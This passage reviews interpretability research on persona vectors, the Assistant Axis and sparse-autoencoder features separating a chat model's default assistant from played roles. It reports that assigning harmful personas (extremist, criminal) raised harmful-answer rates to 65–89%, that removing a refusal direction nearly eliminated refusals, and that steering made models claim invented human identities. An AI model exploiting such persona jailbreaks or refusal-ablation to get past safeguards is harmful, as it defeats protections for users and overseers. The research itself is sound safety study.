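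Persona vectors also work better for some targets than for others. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B toward 50 behaviours. As they raised the coefficient, the score for the target behaviour typically rose and then fell, while coherence fell throughout. *Steering at the Source* (2026) reports that coherence suffers more when steering amplifies a trait than when it suppresses one. Across Bas and Novak's 50 behaviours, the correlation between steering success and the distance between positive and negative examples was −0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero.

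Steering worked much better for personality traits than for public figures. For traits, it scored 90.8 out of 100, compared with 87.9 for instructing the same model to show the trait. For public figures such as Marie Curie, steering scored 51.4 and instructions scored 89.1. Bas and Novak attribute this to the biographical knowledge needed to play Curie, which adding a vector does not supply. A trait vector therefore captures at most one component of a character. A model can have directions for both honesty and dishonesty, whatever character it usually plays.

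### An audit of 53 traits

Most studies extract only a few traits, often ones developers worry about. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) extracts 53 traits from two open models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b, to find out which ones each model shows by default and which it shows only when steered. Seventeen of the traits concern how a clinician talks to a patient, 19 are general traits such as sarcasm and openness, 8 concern teaching young children, and 9 are agentic, meaning they concern carrying out tasks with some independence.

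A judge model scored every response from 0 to 100 for the trait in question. From these scores the researchers computed a baseline B, the average without steering, and a gain Δ, the rise in the score as the steering coefficient went from 0 to 2.5, averaged over the layers they tested. They then sorted the traits by these thresholds:

- A trait is natural if B is at least 70 and Δ is at most 10.
- It is steerable if B is below 70 and Δ is at least 10, with scores trending upward in at least one layer.
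- It is intractable if B is below 70 and Δ is at most 10, or if the method gives no usable signal.

| Traits | Qwen3-8B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician (17) | 6 natural, 10 steerable, 1 intractable | 6 natural, 10 steerable, 1 intractable |
| General (19) | 3 natural, 16 steerable | 7 natural, 7 steerable, 4 intractable |
| Teaching (8) | 6 natural, 2 steerable | 7 natural, 1 steerable |
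| Agentic (9) | 9 natural | 9 natural |

The general traits for gpt-oss-20b add up to only 18 because extraction fails when a model refuses to write the positive examples.

All nine agentic traits, which include being resourceful, collaborative and ethical, were natural in both models. Steering raised their scores by an average of only 3.8 points in Qwen3-8B and 2.4 in gpt-oss-20b. Scores rose most for traits that an assistant normally avoids. Hyperbole rose by more than 40 points in both models, and so did impoliteness in Qwen3-8B.

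A board-certified psychologist who did not know Zeng and colleagues' steering results marked 7 of their 17 clinician traits as desirable and 10 as undesirable. Six of the seven desirable traits, including empathy, trustworthiness and taking responsibility for mistakes, were natural in both models, and none of the undesirable traits was natural in either. The seventh desirable trait was an exploratory stance, which means asking open questions and tolerating uncertainty. The psychologist considered it desirable only in moderation, and neither model showed it strongly by default.

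That makes 16 matches out of 17. If someone picked six of the 17 traits at random, all six would be among the psychologist's seven only about once in 1,800 tries, so the match is unlikely to be luck. But many of the traits have names that make the answer obvious, such as "excessive validation", "over-pathologizing" and "premature reassurance". The agreement shows that the models avoid obvious clinical faults by default, but not whether they do so because of a considerate character or because post-training rewarded many separate examples of good manners.

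### A settled disposition or a full scale

Zeng and colleagues interpret the natural traits as defaults that training has developed. On this reading, steering adds little to a trait such as empathy because the model already tends to be empathetic, as one would expect of a settled character.

A limited scale would produce the same pattern, because a trait with a baseline of 95 can gain at most 5 points, however much the steering changes the model. Any trait with a baseline of 90 or more automatically meets the second condition for "natural". When the researchers predicted the labels from the baseline alone, apart from cases where a model refused to write positive examples, they matched 92.5 percent of the labels for Qwen3-8B and 88.5 percent for gpt-oss-20b. Calling a trait natural therefore adds little to the observation that the model often shows it without being asked.

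Some of the questions also make high baselines likely. One agentic question asks how the model would proceed when a teammate has stopped work near a deadline because the instructions were ambiguous. Almost any competent answer is resourceful. High scores on nine agentic traits could therefore come from one general habit of answering competently, and the judge's scores would not distinguish that habit from nine separate traits.

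A few results fit neither explanation. In gpt-oss-20b, steering toward humour lowered the humour score by 27 points, and steering toward emotional containment, which means staying calm when a patient is distressed, lowered that score by 15. Scores already near the maximum should have stayed there, and reinforcing a settled disposition should not weaken it. A poor vector or damaged text is a more likely cause. Both traits still count as natural because the threshold includes any trait whose score rises by less than 10 points, even if the score falls. The scores are also less reliable because gpt-oss-20b was the judge and so graded its own responses. On three traits in a third model, its scores followed a pattern similar to GPT-4.1-mini's, but that check does not rule out a bias toward its own responses.

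Subtracting the vectors would be a better test, since a trait that scores 95 has plenty of room to fall. If subtracting the empathy vector made a model colder and also less willing to admit mistakes or uncertainty, these traits would seem to share an internal basis, as a settled character requires. If only empathy fell, it would look more like a separate habit. Zeng and colleagues did not test negative coefficients systematically or compare their vectors with random ones of the same length.

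They did add two vectors at once, for all 171 pairs of general traits in Qwen3-8B. In 40 pairs, both traits were steerable alone but scored more than 20 points lower when steered together. None of the 51 pairs that included a natural trait showed this double drop, which is some evidence that natural traits withstand the addition of another vector. But only three of the general traits were natural in this model, one of them being long-windedness, and each natural trait's own vector was also added in every pair.

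### How early trait directions form

Post-training might create an assistant's traits, or it might draw them from what the base model already represents. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, using 17 checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B saved over about 6 trillion tokens of pre-training. They looked for four traits: evil, sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), impoliteness and humour.

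Base models are not trained to follow instructions, so the researchers adapted the method. They described a character called Alex as cruel in one version and kind in another, and had the model complete sentences such as "If Alex found his neighbor's lost wallet with a lot of cash inside". The scoring, averaging and subtraction steps were unchanged.

The first effective vectors appeared after 0.22 percent of pre-training, or roughly 13 billion tokens. Earlier checkpoints could not write enough coherent text in character for the method to work, so the directions may have formed sooner. At 21 billion tokens, the unsteered model continued a sentence about Alex's business competitors by having Alex produce things that nobody else could. With the evil vector added, it wrote that the only way to get rid of the competitors was to kill them. Random vectors of the same size and vectors computed after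 shuffling the examples' labels had little effect on the trait scores. The real vectors had effects three to ten times as large. Humour developed more slowly and was still hard to steer at the end of pre-training.

Vectors from these early checkpoints also steered the finished chat model, although the directions changed considerably by the end of pre-training. The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 (an angle of about 73 degrees) with their counterparts at the end of pre-training, which is still far above chance.

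The stages of post-training affected the traits differently. Supervised fine-tuning made the model harder to steer toward impoliteness but not toward the other traits. Preference tuning weakened steering toward evil and sycophancy more than the other stages did. The final reinforcement learning stage changed little. Results for a second model, Apertus-8B, were broadly similar, except that most of the evil vectors from its pre-training had almost no effect on its chat version.

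Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that pre-training sets the persona and that post-training only adjusts how strongly the model expresses it. Their results support the persona selection model. A direction learned from sentences about a fictional character named Alex also changed how the assistant answered in its own voice, which suggests that the model uses some of the same mechanisms for Alex and the assistant.

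The conclusion is still too strong. The chat model may respond to an old direction without relying on it when nobody is steering. Several different directions can also have the same effect. When the researchers extracted a vector for evil from each of three kinds of text (descriptions, dialogues and stories), the vectors had pairwise cosine similarities below 0.5, yet each worked on all three kinds. Mathematical proofs also show that steering directions are not unique. Three of the four traits tested are ones that developers try to keep out of an assistant, and the experiment did not cover honesty or patience, which would be better candidates for a settled assistant character.

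Other work suggests that the answer differs from one property to another. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared base models with the chat models made from them. For Llama 3.1 8B, a probe they trained on the base model to separate true statements from false ones was almost as accurate on the chat model as the chat model's own probe, and sometimes more accurate. The difference never exceeded 4 percentage points.

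Post-training kept the representation of truth nearly intact but substantially changed the one that controls refusal. Adding the chat model's own refusal direction made the chat model refuse all 100 harmless requests, but adding the base model's refusal direction made it refuse only 8. Removing the chat model's own direction cut its refusals of harmful requests from 98 percent to 1 percent, while removing the base model's direction left them at 95 percent.

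Trait directions that form before post-training reduce how much post-training would have to create, but it may still link these traits into one persistent character. All of that character's traits could already be represented in the base model. Moskvoretskii and colleagues steered each trait separately, so their experiments could not detect such a link.

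## Where the default assistant sits among other characters

In *The Assistant Axis* (January 2026), Lu, Gallagher and colleagues had three open chat models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) each play hundreds of characters. They recorded each model's activations for every character and looked at where the default assistant fell among them.

### Turning roles into points

The researchers used Claude Sonnet 4 to help draw up a list of 275 roles, from analyst and gamer to ghost, oracle and hive. They wrote five system prompts for each role and had the model answer the same 240 questions under each prompt, for 1,200 responses per role. They chose questions that different characters would answer differently, such as how the model views people who take credit for others' work. They also collected 1,200 responses from the default assistant by asking every question once with no system prompt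 and once under each of four prompts such as "Respond as yourself".

GPT-4.1-mini then sorted the responses. In a "fully role-playing" response, the model never mentions being an AI. In a "somewhat role-playing" response, it still identifies as an AI but shows some attributes of the role. The researchers discarded all other responses. For each role, they averaged the middle-layer residual stream over all the tokens of the remaining responses, separately for full and partial role-play. A role could therefore produce two vectors, such as "fully robot" and "somewhat robot", and each model had between 377 and 463 vectors in total.

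Each vector is a point in activation space, and because every role answered the same questions, the points differ mainly by role.

### Principal component analysis

Principal component analysis finds the directions along which a set of points spreads out most. Suppose, with invented numbers, that activations had only two entries and that four roles had these averages:

- reviewer (8, 8)
- ghost (2, 2)
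- teenager (6, 4)
- hive (4, 6)

The mean of the four is (5, 5). Subtracting it leaves (3, 3), (−3, −3), (1, −1) and (−1, 1). These points spread most along the diagonal from ghost to reviewer, so the first principal component runs along (1, 1). The second must be at right angles to the first, so it runs along (1, −1), from hive to teenager. The squared distances from the mean add up to 36 along the first component and 4 along the second, so a role's position along the first accounts for 90 percent of the variance among the four.

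In the real models, 4 components explained 70 percent of the variance between roles in Gemma, 8 in Qwen and 19 in Llama. Lu and colleagues call the space these components span "persona space". The table lists one role near each end of the first three components.

| | Gemma 2 27B | Qwen 3 32B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components for 70% of variance | 4 | 8 | 19 |
| First component | bohemian to engineer | wanderer to evaluator | ghost to consultant |
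| Second component | amateur to theorist | hive to teenager | hive to teenager |
| Third component | philosopher to tutor | caregiver to hacker | idealist to robot |

A role's loading is its cosine similarity with a component. On the first component, role loadings correlate above 0.92 between every pair of models, so models from three developers order these characters in nearly the same way. On the second component, Qwen and Llama still correlate at 0.89, but each correlates with Gemma at less than 0.61. Gemma's third component has almost nothing in common with Qwen's or Llama's.

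The researchers repeated the procedure with 240 traits instead of roles. The first component again separated qualities one would expect of an assistant, such as calmness and conscientiousness, from those one would not, such as flippancy and bitterness.

### The assistant's position

Lu and colleagues computed the components from the role vectors alone. They then projected the default assistant's average activation onto the ten largest components and measured its distance from the nearer end of the roles' range. On the first component the distance was 0.03 of the range, so the assistant was almost at the edge. On the other nine it was between 0.27 and 0.50, where 0.50 is the middle.

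In the invented example, an assistant at (8, 7) would behave similarly. Its position along the first component is the sum of its two entries, 15. The range runs from 4 (ghost) to 16 (reviewer), so the assistant is 0.08 of the range from the nearest edge. Its position along the second component is the first entry minus the second, 1. That range runs from −2 to 2, so the assistant is 0.25 of the range from the nearest edge.

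The default assistant's activations were very similar to those of particular roles. "Generalist" was among the five closest roles in all three models, and "interpreter" and "synthesizer" were among the five closest in two. The closest traits varied more across models. Gemma's assistant was nearest to calm and methodical, Qwen's to pensive and educational, and Llama's to strategic and patient. The first component is nearly the same in all three models, so it is unlikely to contain what distinguishes their assistants.

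### The Assistant Axis

The Assistant Axis is a direction that Lu and colleagues computed without principal component analysis. At any one layer,

a = d − (1/n) Σ rᵢ

where d is the average activation of the default assistant, rᵢ is the vector of one fully played role, and n is the number of such roles. It is the same subtraction that produces a persona vector, with the default assistant on one side and the average of all the other characters on the other. In the invented example the axis is (8, 7) − (5, 5) = (3, 2), which has a cosine similarity of 0.98 with the first component.

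In the real models, the cosine between the axis and the first component was above 0.71 at the middle layer and above 0.60 at every layer. That is far above chance in so many dimensions, but a cosine of 0.71 still means an angle of about 45 degrees, with half of the axis's squared length outside the first component. Beckmann and Butlin treat the first component as the Assistant Axis, and much of the time this does little harm. It fails in Llama 3.1 70B, an earlier relative of one of the three models, where the default assistant did not lie at either end of the first component. Lu and colleagues recommend the subtraction for this reason. The January abstract of *The Assistant Axis* called the axis the leading component of persona space, but the later abstract listed by the ICML conference does not.

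### Steering chat models along the axis

To test whether the axis affects behaviour, Lu and colleagues chose 50 roles close to the assistant, such as lawyer and debugger. Chat models usually accept such a role while describing themselves as an AI. For each role, the researchers asked the model five questions about itself, including "What is your name?", and added multiples of the axis to the activations at a middle layer at every token.

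Steering away from the assistant made all three models more likely to identify as the character they were told to play. When Qwen was told to be a debugger and asked its name, it normally answered that it was Qwen, a language model from Tongyi Lab. After steering, it answered that it was Alex Carter, a software developer with over ten years of experience. When steered in an economist role, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Qwen was the most likely of the three to invent a human life. Gemma more often took on nonhuman identities, and Llama took on human and nonhuman identities equally often.

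Stronger steering often produced mystical, theatrical prose, whatever the role. In the role of a judge, for example, Gemma wrote that it was the gavel and the scale of justice. Anthropic suggests in its summary of the study that this style may lie at the extreme of "average role-playing".

Steering toward the assistant made models harder to misuse. The test used 1,100 pairs of a system prompt and a question, in which the prompt assigned a character likely to help with something harmful, such as an extremist or a criminal. Without steering, the models gave harmful answers to between 65 and 89 percent of the pairs, compared with 0.5 to 4.5 percent when they received the questions alone. Steering reduced the rate substantially, usually without making the models refuse. When Llama was assigned the role of an "eco-extremist" and asked how to disrupt businesses, the steered model proposed boycotts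 and reports to regulators instead of vandalism.

Some of the published examples look more like a loss of context than good judgement. Qwen, playing a hacker and asked how to avoid detection in other people's systems, recommended strong passwords and regular updates. Llama, playing a scientist who ignores contrary evidence, was asked how to design an experiment to get the desired result. When steered toward the assistant, it still listed steps for confirming the hypothesis and did not object, although an honest character would have. These are single responses that the researchers selected as illustrations, so they don't show how common such cases are, and the scoring measured harmfulness rather than honesty.

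### What the axis does in a base model

Lu and colleagues also tested whether this axis exists before post-training. They computed it from the chat versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, then used it to steer the corresponding base models as they completed openings such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as". They collected 400 completions of each opening at each steering strength, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 sorted them by occupation or trait.

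Steering toward the assistant produced more speakers in supportive and professional jobs, such as therapists and consultants, and far fewer with a religious or spiritual purpose. The speakers also described themselves more often as friendly, kind or helpful. Other changes depended on the model. Gemma's speakers became less outgoing and less anxious, while Llama's became less creative and less curious.

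These results suggest that much of the assistant's position comes from helpful people in the pre-training text. A direction that separates a chat model's assistant from its other characters also moved base models, which had not been trained to be assistants, toward therapists and consultants. On this reading, post-training selected a region that already represented helpful professionals and added associations such as being an AI. The early trait vectors that Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted from pre-training checkpoints fit this account, although they concern four separate traits rather than the assistant as a whole.

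The evidence has two weaknesses. The openings call for a job or a self-description, so a push toward sober, practical language could replace psychics with consultants even if it had nothing to do with a helpful character. The sorting scheme also had no label for an AI, so it could not count speakers who described themselves as one. However, the researchers wrote the labels after summarising the completions, so such speakers were probably rare.

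In a second comparison, the base version of Gemma processed responses that the chat version had written, and its first three components had cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 with the chat model's. Because both models processed the same text, this shows that the base model distinguishes a bard's words from an engineer's in much the same way as the chat model, but not that it would organise its own writing around an assistant.

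### Is the axis the assistant's character?

A test for consolidation needs an internal representation of the assistant's character, but the existence of the Assistant Axis is no evidence of a settled character. The subtraction used to compute the axis would return a direction for any model whose default replies differ from its role-play, even one that had learned only stock phrases. Any evidence of a settled character has to come from how the axis relates to the other roles and how it affects behaviour.

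Responses sorted as fully played roles never mention being an AI, whereas one of the default prompts tells the model that it is a large language model, so part of the axis must also represent that difference. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of the assistant's sparse features, builds a similar direction from assistant and role-play responses but uses it explicitly as a measuring scale, not as a unique direction for the assistant. It also reports that features which switch a model between answering as the assistant and telling a story move it along this scale. The model may therefore use some of the same mechanisms to separate the assistant from a role and conversation from fiction.

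The match with the first component depends on which characters researchers choose, though it looked like the best reason to think that being the assistant matters to how a model organises characters. Qin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The Granularity Axis*, reused the 240 questions with a different set of 75 roles. The set had no characters such as ghosts or bards, and each role was defined by the scale at which it operates. The roles covered five levels, from individuals such as a worried parent, through community organisers and hospital administrators, to central bank governors and the president of the World Bank.

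With these roles, the first component represented social scale. In Qwen3-8B it explained 52.6 percent of the variance and had a cosine similarity of 0.97 with the difference between large-scale and small-scale roles. The default assistant sat near the third of the five levels. The scale direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.23 with the Assistant Axis, and removing the Assistant Axis from the activations did not change the order of the roles.

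Qin and colleagues also tested Qwen3-32B, the same model that Lu and colleagues used, at its middle layer. Scale was again the first component, and the default assistant was again nearest the third level. So with the same model and the same questions, the default assistant is at the edge of Lu and colleagues' first component but in the middle of Qin and colleagues'. Scale may be related to the second component that Lu and colleagues found in Qwen and Llama, which runs from hive to teenager, and it may come first in Qin and colleagues' results because they left out the fantastical roles. The assistant's difference from characters such as ghosts contributes much to its position only when the list includes many of them.

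Writing style could explain more of the result. The roles far from the assistant include bards, prophets and tricksters, who speak in a heightened style, and the traits at that end of the axis include "dramatic" and "enigmatic". Lu and colleagues averaged activations over text that the model had written in each role, so a difference in wording would appear as a difference in character. The components in base Gemma are nearly identical, as one would expect if the first component mostly described the text.

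Qin and colleagues controlled for wording by giving the model different role prompts but making it process an identical continuation, taken from the default assistant's answers. The roles largely kept their order on social scale, with rank correlations of 0.93 and 0.96 in two models, so differences in the generated wording were not needed to produce that order. In a related experiment that varied scale, emotion and formality separately, the share of variation linked to scale fell from 94 to 4 percent in one model and from 74 to 15 percent in the other once the models were processing the continuation. Lu and colleagues report no such control for the Assistant Axis, and a similar fall there would mean that much of what they measured was wording.

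Style probably isn't the whole explanation. Under moderate steering, Qwen can identify itself as Alex Carter, the software developer, while writing in ordinary professional prose rather than a theatrical style. Steering toward the assistant also changed which actions the models recommended. The axis seems to influence whether a model responds as itself or as someone else, and how readily it adopts an assigned character's aims.

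That is still far from a set of values. An angel and a demon lie at similar distances from the assistant, yet Qwen was more willing to answer harmful questions after playing the demon. So a model's position on the axis can show that it has left its default role, but not what it has become. A settled assistant character would need honesty and consideration, which could lie along other directions, including ones on which the assistant doesn't stand out from other characters.

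Lu and colleagues found that the components of persona space explained between 19.4 and 33.6 percent of the variation in activations across 18,777 assistant responses from real chats. They think the rest probably concerns content and syntax. The explained share is considerable for a space built from role-play alone, but it doesn't measure how much of the model's behaviour these components control.

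### Straight lines or curved paths

All these measurements assume that persona space is flat, meaning that straight lines and ordinary distances describe it correctly. Lu and colleagues call the assumption that the assistant corresponds to a linear direction "likely flawed". In *PersonaManifold*, Xu, Xu and Wu (2026) argue that the characters a model can play lie on a curved surface within activation space.

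If personas lie on a curved surface, the point halfway along a straight line between two of them may correspond to no character at all, just as the midpoint of a straight line from London to Sydney lies inside the Earth. Xu and colleagues collected about 2,000 personas, three quarters of them invented profiles and the rest literary characters, and recorded activations in three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They connected each persona to its nearest neighbours and defined the distance between any two as the length of the shortest route through this network. They counted steps as longer in directions where personas rarely differ.

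They then tested which distance predicts behaviour. From answers to 150 questions about situations, such as moral choices and risks, they formed groups of three personas: a reference persona, one that behaved like it and one that behaved very differently. A distance measure succeeds when it places the similar persona closer, and guessing would succeed half the time. In Llama 3.1 8B the results were:

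| Distance measure | Correct |
|---|---|
| Straight line | 62.1% |
| Straight line, adjusted for direction | 64.3% |
| Route through the network | 65.8% |
| Route through the network, adjusted for direction | 68.2% |

The other two models gained 5.1 and 5.5 points from the full method. The gain was 11 to 12 points for the quarter of pairs whose route departed most from a straight line, and only 1 to 1.5 points for the quarter whose route departed least. Steering with points along the curved route also produced more coherent characters when the route between the two personas was far from straight. Human raters gave the resulting dialogues 3.82 out of 5 for naturalness, compared with 3.41 for linear steering.

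The evidence for curvature is reasonable, but using a curved geometry improves prediction only modestly, and part of that improvement comes from weighting directions differently, which does not require a curved space. Neither geometry predicted behaviour very well. Xu and colleagues chose easy comparisons, in which the dissimilar persona was at least three times as far from the reference in behaviour as the similar one. Even so, the best measure was wrong almost a third of the time.

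The Assistant Axis would still be valid in a curved space, since researchers can subtract two averages in any geometry and the steering results would still hold, but its meaning would change far from the assistant. Xu and colleagues found that professional personas form dense clusters, while fictional characters occupy sparse regions that diverge from one another. The average of a ghost, a pirate and a hermit may therefore lie where no character does. Strong steering toward that average could push a model off the surface, which is another possible explanation for the mystical prose.

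Curvature matters less if the region around the assistant is nearly flat, as a small enough patch of any smooth surface is. Xu and colleagues cannot tell from their measurements whether the region is flat, because they compared only the other personas with one another. They also subtracted the activations of a model with no persona from every vector, which puts the default assistant at the origin.

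## What other roles share with the assistant

When a chat model plays a janitor, it may switch from the assistant to the janitor, two of the many characters it can produce, or it may remain the assistant and add a janitor's voice and concerns. Researchers cannot tell which parts two characters share from the distance between them in activation space. If training has produced a settled character, some of it should persist in the roles the model plays. If training has produced only a default way of replying, that could disappear as soon as a user asks for something else.

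### Taking a role apart

Sparse autoencoders can help researchers find what roles share by letting them compare which features are active in each role. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders with up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, with fewer than 300 active per token on average. They checked a feature's label by testing whether the concept was reliably present in the text when the feature was active, and whether changing the feature changed the model's behaviour to match. The autoencoders explained at least 65 percent of the variance in activations, so the features can miss a good part of what a model computes.

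In August 2026, Danilov and colleagues applied this method to the assistant in *Many Are My Names*. They studied Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small chat model, at an early, a middle and a late layer (9, 17 and 22 of 34). The model wrote 42,500 short passages of 50 tokens each, in three settings:

- In the assistant setting (7,500 samples), it answered everyday messages in its default role. The researchers had rewritten each of 100 messages to express 25 emotions, directed at the model, the user or a third person.
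- In the role-play setting (30,000 samples), it answered largely the same messages as Jamy, a janitor at a CD store; Jane, an English teacher; a factory robot; or Poppy, a dog.
- In the story setting (5,000 samples), it wrote a story in which a character expressed one of the emotions.

The researchers recorded features at the five tokens between the user's turn and the reply, and at "you" in the message and "I" in the reply. They discarded features that fired in fewer than 40 percent of samples (60 percent for the pronouns), fired about equally often for all speakers and in stories, or depended on the exact wording of the instructions. For example, a role-play feature had to keep firing when "You are" became "You're" or "Respond as".

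They then tested each remaining feature by adding and subtracting its direction at twice its peak strength while the model answered 12 prompts, three times each. A judge model, Qwen-3.7 Max, described what changed. A feature passed if the same effect appeared in at least 10 of 12 texts in two or more of the six test groups (three settings, with the feature added or subtracted). This left 108, 225 and 196 features at the three layers, out of tens of thousands. A person who labelled 191 of the steered texts agreed with the judge model 92 percent of the time after weighting.

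### What played roles keep

Fifteen of the surviving features made other speakers more like the assistant. Six added habits such as offering help, and five made the speaker describe itself as an AI or a language model. The other four, all at layer 9, introduced the assistant as a commentator, who might explain how to play the character instead of playing it. None of 150 random directions had any of these effects.

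The table shows how often some of these features fired, as a percentage of samples.

| Effect when amplified | Assistant | Jamy | Jane | Robot | Poppy | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comforts and validates the user | 99.7 | 99.8 | 100 | 99.5 | 99.5 | 0 |
| Mentions responding to a request | 96.4 | 80.6 | 76.0 | 98.1 | 45.9 | 1.8 |
| Asks whether the user has questions | 85.1 | 89.9 | 100 | 61.0 | 8.9 | 0 |
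| Says it is here to help | 85.4 | 8.4 | 28.5 | 69.3 | 14.2 | 0.1 |
| Identifies as an AI (layer 9) | 94.9 | 74.3 | 77.3 | 98.9 | 47.0 | 21.1 |
| Identifies as Google's Gemma (layer 22) | 86.2 | 11.0 | 22.2 | 67.7 | 28.4 | 0 |

On average, the six habit features fired in 82 percent of assistant samples and 57 percent of role-play samples, so the roles keep much, but not all, of what makes the assistant recognisable. Jamy keeps the comforting feature but mostly loses the one for being here to help. Firing rates also don't show how strongly a feature fires, and the comforting feature is less than half as strong for Poppy as for the assistant.

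The overlap shrinks in later layers. All five speakers share 24 features at layer 9, 20 at layer 17 and 9 at layer 22, while features for a character's own tone and subject matter become more common. Danilov and colleagues conclude that the assistant is the default and that the model builds other roles by adding to it. This resembles the actor view, in which one persona plays another, but with the assistant as the actor.

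This is some evidence that parts of the assistant persist across roles. The evidence is weaker because all four characters are friendly and nearly every message expresses an emotion, so a feature for comforting the user might activate for anyone who replies kindly. A con artist or an extremist would be a better test of whether the assistant's consideration persists in a role that opposes it.

The steering evidence shows that amplifying a feature can produce assistant-like behaviour, but in a preliminary check, removing a single feature rarely changed the associated behaviour. Danilov and colleagues suggest that several features carry the same information, which is plausible but leaves open how much the model relies on any one of them.

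### Characters in stories

Story characters have almost none of these assistant features. At the three layers, 30, 44 and 24 features were clearly present in both the assistant and role-play, but only 1, 7 and 4 were clearly present in both the assistant and stories. Steering five of the six habit features affected the assistant and the played roles but not story characters.

Part of this contrast comes from the filter that removed evenly distributed features. The filter computes the entropy of a feature's firing rates across six categories (the assistant, four other roles and stories), scaled so that the maximum is 1, and discards features that score above 0.95. This removes a feature that fires equally often in all six categories, which scores 1, but keeps one that fires equally often for the five speakers and never in stories, which scores ln 5 / ln 6, or about 0.90. The counts would therefore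 omit any feature that the assistant shared evenly with both the other roles and stories.

Only the role-play setting includes a user in distress, so a feature for comforting the user is unlikely to fire when the model is asked for a story. The researchers also used different characters in the two settings. A fairer comparison would have the model play Jane in one sample and write a story about Jane in another, with someone in distress in both.

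The assistant is also partly present in stories. One of the commentator features at layer 9 fired in every story sample and in no other samples, and amplifying it made the model describe a story instead of writing one. This feature may belong to the step in which the model starts acting on the user's request, before any character speaks.

Even with these reservations, the results suggest that post-training has not reduced the network to a single character, since the model can still write characters that have little connection to the assistant. This doesn't count against consolidation, because a novelist with firm values can write a convincing murderer. A settled assistant character could be evident in which stories the model agrees to write and how it handles them, but the study measured neither.

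### Immersive Simulation Mode

Two features at layer 9 distinguish playing a character from describing one. The first usually fires briefly as the reply begins. It fired in 8 percent of assistant samples, in 91 to 100 percent of samples for each role, and in every requested story. The second stays active through stretches of a character's speech. It fired in 4 percent of assistant samples, in 45 percent of samples for the Jane role, in at least 97.5 percent for each of the other three roles, and in every story. Danilov and colleagues call the associated state Immersive Simulation Mode and think other features also contribute to it.

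When asked to play Lyra, an elven archivist, the unsteered model described her silver spectacles and moss-green velvet robe before she introduced herself. With the second feature subtracted, Lyra gave a short, cheerful greeting in the assistant's usual style. The same subtraction made a story about a robot begin with an announcement that a short story would follow. Adding the feature had the opposite effect. When asked for its name, the model produced a literary passage about sunlight and a painting.

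The mode sometimes appears when nobody has asked for a role or a story, mostly after emotional messages. The second feature fired in up to 23 percent of samples in which users expressed stress and up to 16 percent in which they expressed anger. Playful messages could also activate it. When a user called the model a "wise digital oracle" and asked it to settle an argument over a shared drive, the model replied with a stage direction about adjusting its digital spectacles. With the feature subtracted, the model offered to help in its usual way.

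The researchers repeated the study on Llama-3.1-8B, using autoencoders that another group had trained. Nine features made speakers more like the assistant. They fired in 74 percent of assistant samples and 56 percent of role-play samples on average, and in at most 0.1 percent of stories. One feature behaved like the immersion features in Gemma. It fired in none of the assistant samples, but in at least 99.8 percent of samples for every role and in all requested stories. It also fired in 86 percent of samples in which the model continued a story someone had begun, so it can fire without an explicit request for fiction.

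In longer emotional conversations, Gemma entered the mode sooner than Llama. Qwen-3.7 Max played the user in 12 emotional and 12 neutral conversations of ten turns each. In the emotional ones, Gemma entered the mode with its first reply, and the feature averaged 72 percent of its usual role-play level. In Llama, the feature started at zero and reached the role-play level by the fourth turn. The feature stayed near zero in both models during the neutral conversations. In three of the emotional conversations, Llama repeated safety refusals instead of becoming theatrical, so the mode does not determine everything the model does.

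The distinction has been replicated, so it is unlikely to be a quirk of one model or one set of autoencoders. The immersion features change how a character speaks, but nobody has shown that they change what the character values. Lyra, for example, is still the same character when her velvet robe disappears. A settled assistant should stay honest and considerate whether or not it is immersed in a role. Testing that would require questions where honesty matters, to see, for example, whether an immersed character will deceive the user outside the fiction.

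### Which texts each persona claims

If the assistant remains in the background while a model plays a role, the model may also use it as a point of comparison. In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, Asvin G. (2026) tested this by asking Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct which texts it had written. The model first wrote one-sentence summaries of 30 news articles as each of 22 characters, including a librarian, a pirate, a dragon and Shakespeare. It then judged the summaries as each character and as the default assistant. For each pairing of writer and judge, G. recorded the probability that the model answered "Me" when asked who had written the text.

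The model recognised texts from its current role fairly well, with an average probability of 0.78. As the assistant, it claimed the librarian's summaries with a probability of 0.89 and the pirate's with a probability of 0.05. G. measured each character's distance from the assistant by comparing average activations at layer 5 under the two prompts. The farther a character was from the assistant, the less often the assistant claimed its texts (correlation −0.88).

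These claims reflect resemblance more than authorship, since the assistant was about as confident that it had written the base model's summaries as that it had written its own. The distance may also largely measure style, because a pirate's summary of a news article differs from an assistant's mainly in its wording. Still, the correlation shows that a character's position in activation space predicts a judgement the model makes about text, which is a small piece of evidence that the geometry matters for behaviour.

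More surprisingly, evaluators other than the assistant often made asymmetric claims. As the pirate, the model claimed the dragon's summaries with probability 0.97, but as the dragon it claimed the pirate's with probability 0.30. No measure of distance between the two roles could explain this, because the distance is the same in both directions.

G. found a better predictor in how uncertain the model is about each next token as it reads. Let H be the entropy of its predictions, averaged over a text, which is low when the model can easily guess how the text will continue. For a text and an evaluator e, the predictor is

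advantage = H(as the assistant) − H(as e)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the entropy on one of the dragon's summaries is 2.0 when the model plays the assistant and 1.2 when it plays the pirate. The advantage is the first number minus the second, regardless of who wrote the summary. Here it is 0.8, so the model playing the pirate should tend to say it wrote the summary. On a librarian's summary, the entropies might be 1.1 and 1.5, giving an advantage of −0.4, so the model playing the pirate should tend to deny writing it.

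To check whether the assistant was special, G. replaced it in the formula with each of the 22 characters in turn. For seven of the eight most distinctive evaluators, the assistant was among the three best of the 23 references. For evaluators close to it, such as the professor, it ranked between 15th and 22nd. No reference worked this way for the assistant itself, and the base model did not work as a reference for these assistant-like evaluators either.

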